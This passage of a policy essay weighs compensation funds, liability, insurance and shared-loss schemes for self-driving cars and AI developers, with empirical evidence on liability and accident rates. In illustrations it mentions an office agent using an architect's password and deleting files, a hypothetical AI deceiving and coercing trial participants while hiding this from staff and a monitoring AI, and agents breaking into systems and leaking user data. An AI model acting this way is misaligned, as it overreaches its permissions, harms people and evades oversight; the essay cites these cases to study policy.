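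Claimants can do much worse under a fund with stricter rules. People who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them have to use a separate federal programme, which had decided 8,004 claims of all kinds by June 2026 and found only 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

### New Zealand's accident scheme

In New Zealand, the girl would have the same claim if she had fallen off a swing. According to a presentation published by the Actuaries Institute, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) covers accidental injuries wherever they happen, including at home and on the road. The scheme grew out of a 1967 royal commission led by Judge Owen Woodhouse, which compared suing for negligence to a lottery. Injured people gave up the right to sue for ordinary damages, though they can still seek exemplary damages for outrageous conduct.

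New Zealand's accident compensation scheme avoids Goudkamp's objection to the British law on self-driving cars, since a pedestrian's compensation does not depend on what kind of car hit her. It does much less to make developers careful. The levies fall on vehicle owners, employers and workers, according to the Accident Compensation Corporation's *Service Agreement 2025 2026* (2025). A robotaxi company would pay as the owner of its fleet, but a firm that only supplied driving software would pay nothing for the pedestrians its software injured. In 2015, New Zealand began charging owners less for safer car models, which indirectly rewarded manufacturers by making those models cheaper to own. The government ended the policy in 2019.

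Covering everyone is expensive. Libatique (2026) reports in *Two million injury claims hit ACC in a single year* that road injuries made up less than 2 percent of claims in 2025 but cost nearly ten times as much per claim as sports injuries. People who can't work receive 80 percent of their lost earnings, and since July 2026 those on long-term payments can receive up to NZ$2,466.20 a week (Libatique, 2026, *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*).

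The corporation ran a deficit of NZ$1.5 billion in 2024/25, and its reserves were NZ$13.8 billion short. ACC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) attributes most of that shortfall to the previous year. One cause was a court ruling that widened eligibility. Later levy payers will have to cover the shortfall unless investments do better than expected or the government cuts benefits. A robotaxi fund could have the same problem. If a developer injured many people and then left the market, its competitors would be paying for the victims' care decades later. The fund could reduce that risk by charging each developer for the full lifetime cost of an injury in the year it happened.

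### Uninsured and untraced drivers

Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau deals with the narrower problem of victims whom compulsory insurance fails to protect. Insurers set it up in 1946 to pay people injured by negligent uninsured drivers, according to its *MIB Tax strategy* (2025), and it now also pays those injured by drivers who cannot be traced. Every motor insurer must belong and pay a levy.

A victim who claims from the bureau still has to show that the driver was at fault. The bureau can try to recover what it pays from the uninsured driver, although many such drivers have little money. Insured drivers and their insurers remain liable for the accidents those drivers cause, so the bureau barely affects their incentives.

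The insurers that pay the levy can help prevent these injuries, even though they did not cause them. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *2025 Business Plan* (2025) explains that every uninsured driver taken off the road reduces both the levy and honest motorists' premiums. The bureau therefore checks its records for uninsured cars, writes to their owners and runs a helpline for police at the roadside. Police seized almost 160,000 uninsured cars in 2025, though people still drive an estimated 300,000 every day (TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026)).

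### Three proposals for self-driving cars

The law professor Tracy Pearl based her proposal, *Compensation at the Crossroads*, on the vaccine programme. Congress would tax each sale of a fully autonomous vehicle, with the buyer and seller each paying half. Anyone injured by such a vehicle would have to file a claim with the fund first, and could then accept its offer or sue. The fund would not cover property damage. Pearl wanted to give courts time to work out how product liability applies to driving software, and to spare manufacturers unpredictable lawsuits in the meantime.

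She roughly estimated that the fund would pay out $2 billion a year, or $270 per vehicle if manufacturers sell 7.4 million. That may be too low. If self-driving cars did half of all American driving and caused a tenth as much injury per mile as today's cars, medical bills from their crashes would be about $1.6 billion a year, based on Blincoe's figure of $31 billion for crash-related medical costs in 2019. That would leave only $400 million of the fund's yearly payout for lost wages, deaths and everything else.

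A tax on sales is also a poor measure of risk. A robotaxi that drives 60,000 miles a year would be taxed the same as a family car that drives 12,000, and a dangerous model the same as a safe one. Pearl recognises the second problem and would require manufacturers to share safety data with the federal road-safety regulator and fix the faults it identified, or lose the fund's protection. This would help with faults the regulator could find, but it would not reward safety work that only the company could see.

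Taking the fund's protection away from the least cooperative manufacturers would also penalize the pedestrians their cars hit. Those pedestrians would lose guaranteed compensation and would have to prove a defect in an ordinary lawsuit.

Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, published by the Brookings Institution, propose a voluntary federal fund but leave most of its rules open. They suggest financing it by charging manufacturers per mile, possibly with some federal money. A manufacturer would then pay more as its fleet drove more, but it wouldn't pay less for making each mile safer. Totaro and Raso also ask whether to exclude negligent manufacturers. If the fund decided this before paying victims, they would have to wait while it investigated fault, and the fund was meant to avoid disputes over fault. It would do better to pay victims first and then recover the money from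 the manufacturer.

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) sets out the most detailed plan, called "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". A national fund would pay for bodily injuries arising from the operation of a highly automated vehicle, whether or not the vehicle had a defect. Manufacturers would pay levies based at first on market share and, once there was enough data, on how often and how badly each manufacturer's vehicles injured people. Manufacturers could pass some of the cost to their suppliers by contract.

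Victims would mostly lose the right to sue the manufacturer. They could still seek punitive damages for extreme misconduct where state law allowed it, and sue outsiders such as a hacker who caused the crash. The fund would pay medical expenses without a cap, apart from small charges to the patient, and up to $1 million for lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries and up to $1 million for a death.

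The girl in Santa Monica might still have trouble getting compensation. Abraham and Rabin would deny it in rare cases where the victim was overwhelmingly responsible, such as when a pedestrian steps directly in front of the vehicle. But they also write that automated vehicles perhaps should be able to avoid people who run into the street. A statute could settle this by excluding only adults who behaved recklessly.

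The plan would take effect only when a quarter of all registered vehicles in the United States, or roughly 70 million, were highly automated, which could take decades. Until then, people hit by these vehicles would have to rely on existing law. Counting registrations also understates the risk to pedestrians, since a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. One advantage of the long wait is that manufacturers would have years of crash records by the time the fund opened, so it could charge established manufacturers based on those records from the first day and skip most of the market-share phase.

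### What an injured pedestrian would receive

Suppose a driverless car injures a woman crossing the road. Her medical care costs $400,000, she loses $600,000 in wages, and a jury would value her pain and lost quality of life at $1 million. The table shows what she would receive, before legal fees and small patient charges. Pearl leaves the limit on pain and suffering open, so the figure is based on the vaccine programme's limit of $250,000.

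| | If she can prove a defect | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lawsuit against the manufacturer | $2,000,000 | Nothing |
| Pearl's fund | $1,250,000, or she can sue for $2,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Abraham and Rabin's fund | Up to $1,500,000 | Up to $1,500,000 |
| Brookings proposal | Not specified, or she can sue for $2,000,000 | Not specified |
| New Zealand's rules | About $880,000, plus any lump sum for permanent impairment | The same |

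If she won a lawsuit and her lawyer took 40 percent of the damages, she would keep $1.2 million. With a 30 percent chance of winning, the lawsuit would be worth $360,000 to her on average, so any of the funds with known benefits would be better. A lawsuit is worth more to someone with strong evidence and a very large non-financial loss, such as Dillon Angulo in the Key Largo case. Neither Pearl's fund nor Abraham and Rabin's would have covered him, because Autopilot needed a human driver.

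The developer's incentive could improve too. Once its levy reflected its record, it would pay Abraham and Rabin's fund up to $1.5 million of the woman's $2 million loss, or 75 percent, which is above the 60 percent threshold. Lawsuits would give it no clear reason to take precautions if victims could prove a defect in only 30 percent of the cases where it had skipped them. People who object that funds weaken deterrence often assume that the lawsuits those funds replace would have succeeded.

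During the phase when levies are based on market share, however, a developer with a tenth of the market would bear only 7.5 percent of the harm it caused. Even after that phase, a small fleet's levy would depend heavily on luck, as its insurance premium would, unless the fund based the levy on software tests.

Abraham and Rabin also expect large savings on legal costs. They cite a 1991 estimate by the research organisation RAND that a true no-fault scheme for car accidents would spend only about 7 cents of every dollar on them. The vaccine programme spent 31 cents of every dollar on lawyers and their expenses in 2025. A car accident fund should spend a smaller share, because it is usually obvious that the car hit the victim, whereas an illness that follows a vaccination may have another cause. People would still argue about how much lost earnings and permanent injuries were worth.

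### Who would join a voluntary fund?

Membership of the Brookings fund would be voluntary, and manufacturers could also decline to join under Pearl's proposal. Abraham and Rabin considered letting manufacturers choose which vehicles to enrol but were wary of it. A company facing many lawsuits over a faulty design might join to save money instead of fixing the fault.

If membership were voluntary and courts would make each developer in the first table pay for all the harm it caused, the careful developer would leave the fund, because it would expect to pay $750,000 inside and $500,000 outside. The careless developer would then be the only member, with a levy of $1 million, and the careful developer's victims would have to sue for compensation. An experience-rated levy would remove the careful developer's reason to leave. Compulsory membership without such a levy would keep it in the fund,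 but it would still be subsidizing the careless developer.

### Funds for harm caused by AI

In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some kinds of robots, backed by a fund for damage that no insurance covered. This arrangement resembles the Motor Insurers' Bureau and would leave most incentives intact. But the Parliament also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a fund. In the robotaxi example, a contribution that limited a strictly liable developer's payments to $5 million per accident would remove its reason to take precautions. The Parliament also raised the possibility of a single fee when a robot went on sale, which could not reflect anything the robot did afterwards.

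Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers people harmed by AI systems from other countries. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. A patient who receives dangerous advice may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran points to the international scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines, which covered countries with weak courts and did not require proof of fault. She also draws on the layers of private and public cover for nuclear power.

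According to Tran, many scholars accept no-fault payment for harm whose cause is hard to establish, but far fewer want governments to guarantee the money. Vaccines protect the public, whereas AI companies develop their products largely for profit, so a public guarantee could leave the companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. Countries might also compete to offer the easiest terms. Her argument supports having the industry finance a fund, with public money used mainly where a government runs the system or has sponsored its testing.

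An AI fund would also need wider coverage than the road proposals. Pearl's fund and Abraham and Rabin's pay only for bodily injury, so neither would compensate the architect whose project files an office agent deleted. Covering financial loss would invite many more claims, some of them invented, so the fund would need firm limits on which losses counted. It would also need a basis for its charges. Robotaxi companies can report miles driven, but the number of actions an agent takes may not reflect its risk, since drafting a thousand emails may be less risky than making a single bank transfer.

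The case for a fund is strongest where victims cannot find out who harmed them, as when unidentified agents damage a website. But the fund can't charge the right developer in those cases. It has to spread the cost, so careful developers pay for careless ones, much as members of a clearing house cover another member's default. This is a good reason to keep the part of the fund that covers such cases small. Where the responsible company is known, the fund can pay the victim just as quickly and then charge that company.

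A shared levy for the remaining cases would still give developers a collective reason to make agents easier to trace. If they could identify an agent, they would not have to compensate its victims through the levy, just as insurers in Britain pay less when police seize uninsured cars.

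## Would any of these rules reward a developer for investing in alignment?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits that protect others. The office agent that logged in with an architect's password could do its job but did it in a way nobody wanted. Weil and colleagues distinguish alignment failures like this from capability failures, such as a robotaxi that doesn't recognise a child in time. They expect capability failures to become rarer as the technology improves. Alignment failures could become more harmful, because a more capable system can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

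### Three kinds of safety spending

Liability works best when a developer already knows what is wrong. In the earlier example, a check on office agents' deletions cost $1 million a year and prevented $3 million in losses. An application builder that had to pay for those losses would recover the cost of the check within months. Negligence law would also give the builder a reason to add the check, because a victim could easily argue that leaving a known fault in place was careless.

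Monitoring deployed agents can catch undiscovered faults, so it also reduces a developer's liability. But it produces records that victims can use in court. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that negligence law may discourage developers from investigating or documenting their models' risks. Strict liability would largely remove this drawback, as it would for reports on cyberattacks.

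Alignment research studies why AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and how to train systems that don't. A developer has to pay for it long before knowing whether it will work. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls the results a public good, because any number of companies can use an idea at once and its inventor can rarely keep it secret. Liability also rewards research only for preventing harm that victims could have traced to an AI system. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

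Customers pay for some alignment work, since an agent that does what its user meant is easier to sell. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research on frequent, visible mistakes but too little on rare catastrophes. The evidence includes OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. The survey is weak evidence because it measures opinions about priorities, not what more research would achieve.

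### What one developer gains from research

As an invented example, suppose five AI developers of equal size each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. A $1 billion research project would halve that chance for a year at every developer that used the results. If all five used them, the project would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm.

A developer that had to pay for all the harm its own models caused would save only $500 million, so it would not fund the project alone. It would gain by paying a fifth of the cost, $200 million, if the other four did the same. But each would do better still by letting the others pay and copying the results.

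If each developer has only $30 billion to lose, the project saves it $150 million, which is too little to justify paying even a fifth of the cost. Developers' ability to pay for a catastrophe therefore affects whether they would cooperate to prevent one.

### Could the leading developers pay?

Trout concluded that in 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a $20 billion liability, but many start-ups could not. Each of the four had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and $20 billion was roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company.

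Trout was less sure about the largest start-ups, whose revenue was growing so fast that figures soon became outdated. In mid-2025 OpenAI projected $13 billion in revenue for the year, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. At those rates, $20 billion equalled about a year and a half of revenue for OpenAI and ten years for Anthropic.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable, and OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, according to one report. Much of their value lay in algorithms and staff, which victims can't easily turn into money. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, so either might have been able to raise $20 billion. But it would have had to raise the money just after a disaster that might frighten investors away.

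Much larger losses are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the coronavirus pandemic's cost to the United States. If an AI system helped someone release a comparable virus, any company held liable for the damage would go bankrupt.

Trout nevertheless concluded that limited assets were not the main problem, and doubted that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That is a guess about two people, and a large company can survive a loss of that size. If the loss were a trillion dollars, even Alphabet would have far less to lose than its victims.

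### The race for customers and the hope of rescue

Competition can lead a developer to release a model too early, even if the developer is fully liable for harm and can pay. Suppose that studying a model for two more months would prevent $300 million in expected harm but cost the developer $500 million in profit, $450 million of which would go to rivals who serve its customers instead. The delay would be worthwhile for society, because it would prevent $300 million in harm for about $50 million in lost profit across all developers. The developer would still release the model early, because waiting would reduce its expected liability by only $300 million.

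A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing so alone. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, on this pressure. Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it would happen with or without him. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

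Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout thinks this is likely only if a disaster is large enough to need an emergency response and the industry seems vital to the economy or national security. Help could include cheap loans, government contracts or emergency services, even for a company that never went bankrupt. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that such help was quite limited. A disaster could also lead to a crackdown, as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident did in 1979. Fear of a crackdown encourages care, but a careless developer would bear only part of the damage it does to the industry.

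### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes extra damages after smaller accidents as a way to collect for a catastrophe before it happens. In a hypothetical example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then harms 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each.

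Ordinary damages would be $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the court would award each participant another $20 million. A developer facing such awards would have a strong reason to learn why its systems deceive people, including through research that goes beyond current industry practice.

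The award would be hard to calculate because it depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 0.02 percent, the extra damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and that a jury can at least examine a system that has already failed.

Even if the estimate is correct, charging $2 billion makes the developer bear the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion in expected harm. Under the multiplier described earlier, the award would have to be $20 billion, which some developers could not pay.

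The rule could also reward developers for training their systems to avoid small, visible misconduct without changing what the systems would do when the stakes were higher. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the danger. Weil would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is connected to the larger risk. That would help only if a court could tell when preventing the smaller harm also prevented the larger one, a question alignment researchers are trying to answer.

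American law would also have to change, because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards many times the ordinary damages. In the clinical-trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1.

In 2026, besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government Medicare portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI. These incidents look like the warnings Weil has in mind, but a court can add punitive damages only if a victim sues and wins.

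The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute compares developers' work to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but the rule would not by itself make a developer pay for harm beyond its assets.

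Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests legislation to divert part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The fund could pay for research that no single developer would finance, but it would have no money until someone won a case.

### Making rivals share the loss

Friedman would make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. In the example with five developers, the one that caused the $100 billion catastrophe would pay the $30 billion it could afford, and the other four would pay $17.5 billion each.

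This would make the research project worth more to each developer. The project would halve the risk at all five, saving each developer $150 million on its own possible catastrophes and $350 million on its rivals'. Paying $200 million towards it would then be well worthwhile. Each developer would also have a reason to give useful results away, because making a rival's model safer would reduce its own expected bill. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law for such agreements.

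Sharing losses often creates moral hazard, but Friedman's basic design mostly avoids it because the developer responsible for the harm has to exhaust its own money first. Friedman is less sure that this is wise for AI, since the bankruptcy of a developer close to a safety breakthrough could leave its technology with a more reckless company. Sharing losses earlier would keep that developer in business but reduce how much it stood to lose.

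The method of dividing the loss is a bigger weakness. Friedman suggests setting each developer's share by its riskiness, estimated from measures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. None of these measures falls when a developer aligns its models better. A company that halved its risk through research would still owe the same share of a rival's catastrophe, though it could have owed less by staying smaller.

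### How nuclear operators cover one another

American nuclear power has a similar system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owners of each plant must buy $500 million in private liability insurance. Under a 1975 amendment, the owners of every covered reactor must also contribute if an accident costs more than that.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum contribution at $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide up to $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge could raise the contribution to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. The American Nuclear Society says owners would pay in annual instalments.

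The Act also limits the industry's liability. If an accident cost $100 billion, the owners and their insurers would pay about 16 percent, and Congress would have to decide what to do about the rest. Critics cited by the reference publisher EBSCO call this a subsidy. They have a point, because owners pay no premium for the risk above the limit, but the subsidy's value depends on how likely such an accident is.

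Congress wanted money to be available for victims and also wanted private companies to invest in nuclear power, according to a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The companies got a limit on what they could lose, and in exchange the public got a larger guaranteed sum than one bankrupt owner could have paid.

Shared losses might also make owners watch one another. Trout considers American nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects plants and reports on how well companies run them. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses the inspections to set premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

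Price-Anderson deserves only limited credit for this. The owners had shared liability from 1975 but did not create either body until after Three Mile Island, when they saw that one company's accident could turn the public against them all. That is a concern for Friedman's proposal, which relies on developers to start monitoring one another before a disaster. But developers would have far more at stake than the reactor owners. In the example, each developer could owe $17.5 billion, compared with $165.9 million per reactor.

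Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can impose strict rules in return for limiting liability. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A liability limit would therefore weaken developers' incentive to find out, and regulators wouldn't know what rules to impose instead.

### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

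Trout would require only the few developers of the most advanced models to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need a minimum of about $2 billion in cover, and the policy could not exclude disasters such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurance company it owned, since it would still bear the risk itself.

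Conventional insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million. Trout sees this as a chance to push developers into forming a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly at a higher price. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for smaller catastrophe policies. At that rate, $2 billion in cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

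A mutual insurer could spread the cost of research among its members and have their engineers assess one another's systems. It would also keep more of the benefit than a single developer could, because safer models at every member would reduce the claims it pays.

The amount of cover Trout suggests may be too small to give members much reason to fund research. In the example, $2 billion in insurance would raise the losses developers bear in each catastrophe from $30 billion to $32 billion. If premiums accurately reflected the risk, the project would save each developer $160 million, still less than its $200 million share of the cost. The cover would have to exceed $10 billion for all five to gain by paying. With less cover, the mutual would need the power to make members contribute.

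Trout also concedes that an insurer would not pay for research into entirely new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. It would be more likely to support tests for dangerous abilities and methods of controlling agents that might misbehave. Those are useful, but research into new ways of building AI might matter most if current training methods can't produce reliably aligned systems.

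Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any insurer could price these risks, because there are few past incidents and little agreement about which safeguards work. Trout replies that an insurer can demand precautions without knowing exactly how much they reduce the risk, and that even crude premiums based on company size would discourage companies from expanding too fast. Those premiums would not reward alignment, though, because a developer would pay the same whether or not its alignment research succeeded.

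### The government as insurer of last resort

Some losses are too large for any mutual. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster causing $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew cover, much as the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction after September 11, 2001. They suggest adding government support and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

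Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against these losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Since there is no record of such disasters, the government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own. It would encourage honesty with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert would give an answer and predict what the others would say, and answers more common than predicted would score higher.

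The fees would reward research before any accident happened. A developer that convinced the experts its models were safer would pay less the following year. The fees could not compensate the victims if the models caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure, so Trout compares the fees to a tax on dangerous activity and suggests spending the money on safety.

The table applies these arrangements to the five developers. It assumes that premiums and fees match the true risk.

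| Arrangement | Part of a $100 billion catastrophe that developers pay for | Saving to each developer if all use the research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $30 billion | $150 million |
| $2 billion in compulsory insurance | $32 billion | $160 million |
| $20 billion in compulsory insurance | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Shared residual liability | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Government insurance for the remaining $70 billion | $100 billion | $500 million |

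No arrangement in the table would give one developer enough reason to pay the whole $1 billion. Someone still has to collect from all five developers, and a mutual or a government can do that more easily than a court.

The fees would probably be less accurate than this assumes. In a 2023 survey cited by Friedman, the median AI expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, but a tenth of respondents gave at least 25 percent. A scoring rule can encourage experts to report what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. If experts disagreed this much about a single developer's risk, the developer's fee could differ fivefold depending on whose answers the government used.

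### Safety rules first

Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer to have both regulation and tort law, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. A regulator can require tests before a model causes harm, and the requirement doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay for a disaster. It also applies to the developers that most underestimate their own risk, which may be the most eager to release models under liability alone.

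Weil answers that regulators are good at making companies adopt established precautions but poor at making them discover new ones. This objection is serious when the missing precaution is a reliable method of alignment. A regulator could order developers to spend a fixed share of their budgets on research, but developers might meet the target by relabeling ordinary product work as research.

The two sides disagree less about research. Weil accepts that liability can't solve the public-good problem and recommends prizes, subsidies and philanthropy. Public money seems the most direct way to fund work that every developer could use. Liability would then give developers a reason to adopt the results, even costly ones that customers wouldn't notice.

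Schwarcz and Wolff would start with disclosure. They support SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers report their risks and safeguards. The law caps a developer's fine at $1 million, even after an incident that causes over 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine is 0.1 percent of the harm from a $1 billion disaster, so the law's value depends almost entirely on the information it produces.

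Outside auditors may provide more information, and six US companies have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026. Friedman suggests that developers that shared liability could also require audits of one another.

An audit could help a court decide what reasonable care requires, and give an insurer a reason to charge one developer less than another. Both uses depend on who can see the report. A developer that fears lawsuits will want a narrow audit and a confidential result. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by treating a thorough investigation as evidence of care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest. Auditors will probably find it easier to check whether a company monitors its agents than to judge the quality of its alignment research.

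## Have liability rules changed accident rates?

The accident model predicts that people will cause less harm if they have to pay for more of it. Economists have tested this mainly on motorists and pilots, because lawmakers changed those groups' liability at known dates. There is less evidence on manufacturers, and the robotaxi records are too recent to settle the question.

### No-fault car insurance

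By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under this system, injured people claim on their own insurance regardless of who caused the crash, and they can sue the other driver only if their injuries pass a threshold set by law. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued. If the threat of being sued makes people drive more carefully, road deaths should have risen in those states compared with the others.

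Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, compared fatal accident rates in every state from 1968 to 1994. They allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault, and still found significantly more fatal accidents under it. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. Nationwide, that would be 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year.

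By contrast, David Loughran examined accident trends from 1967 to 1989 in a 2001 study for RAND and found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states. Earlier studies also conflicted. According to Cohen and Dehejia, a 1982 study found that no-fault increased deaths, but two other researchers found the opposite in 1986 when they repeated its analysis with more years of data.

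Most of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, which could itself have changed how people drove, so Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states only with states that also required insurance. But when they looked only at the four-year window around each change in the law, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This may be just because the sample was smaller, or because the 6 percent includes the effects of other changes over three decades.

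A death usually meets the threshold for a lawsuit, so the laws mostly ended suits over lesser injuries. Drivers who take less care risk fatal crashes as well as minor ones, so deaths could still have risen, but a 6 percent increase seems large for such an indirect effect. On balance, the evidence favors some increase in deaths, but its size is uncertain.

Cohen and Dehejia also studied compulsory insurance in states without no-fault. It reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13 percent. They estimated that each one-point drop raised deaths by about 2 percent, because newly insured drivers had less to lose from a crash. That implies about 5 percent more deaths, but a direct comparison of death rates showed no clear change after states made insurance compulsory. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully. If so, the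 moral hazard was real, but the law as a whole may have caused few additional deaths.

Raising the required amount of insurance could have a similar effect. *On the Road Again* reports that between 1982 and 2006, states that raised their insurance minimums tended to have higher traffic death rates. This is weak evidence about companies, though, because motorists can be hurt in their own crashes and so have a reason to drive carefully whatever the law says about damages. The managers of a robotaxi company aren't in the car, so liability could matter more to them than to the drivers in these studies.

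### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

Product liability is harder to test, because a change in the law usually affects both manufacturers and their customers. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 avoided this problem by barring most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft over accidents more than 18 years after delivery. The manufacturers had already built these planes, so any change in the planes' accident rate had to come mainly from owners and pilots.

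*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to measure that change. Accidents became about 13.6 percent less likely once the manufacturer was safe from lawsuits, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

Helland and Tabarrok describe their method in a 2008 draft, where they estimated the fall in accidents at about 11 percent. They followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law. They then looked only at the years after 1994, as individual planes turned 18, and found almost the same fall. When they ran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the fall disappeared, so it was probably not just an effect of planes reaching 18.

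Pilots and owners became more careful. They retired old planes sooner and flew less at night. To study other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on the weather alone, since the planes in those accidents should be fairly typical of all planes. After the law, more of the older planes in this group had passed a recent inspection, and more of their pilots had filed flight plans and worn seat belts.

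It is less clear how many serious injuries this prevented. In the draft, minor accidents accounted for the entire fall, although Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on that result because it was based on few accidents. In a later summary, Tabarrok wrote that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell.

The law still lets bystanders (anyone not aboard) sue the manufacturer, however old the plane is. The study therefore supports the earlier point that full compensation can make victims less careful, but only for victims who can reduce the risk. It can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, because it compared planes whose designs were already fixed.

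### Lawsuits and new products

Research on manufacturers mostly measures innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally spent more on research. At the average level of liability, the effect was a 15 percent increase in research spending relative to firm size, but at very high levels it reversed. The study's main weakness is that it compared different firms at roughly the same time, because industries with dangerous products may need both more insurance and more research, even if neither causes the other.

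The effects of liability are easier to see when it changes suddenly. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. Fearing similar lawsuits, some other suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the bankruptcy. The 2019 draft put the fall in implant patents at 36 percent, even without jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Patents don't measure injuries, so the fall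 could mean that patients lost useful implants, avoided dangerous ones, or both.

According to the draft, the same thing could happen in artificial intelligence and robotics, where large suppliers serve many start-ups that could not pay for a serious accident. A model developer that earned a few thousand dollars from the maker of an office agent, then faced a $200,000 claim over the agent, might stop supplying such firms. But the case for holding the developer liable is stronger than the case against DuPont, because DuPont had little say in how Vitek designed its implants, while a model developer can train its model not to use strangers' passwords.

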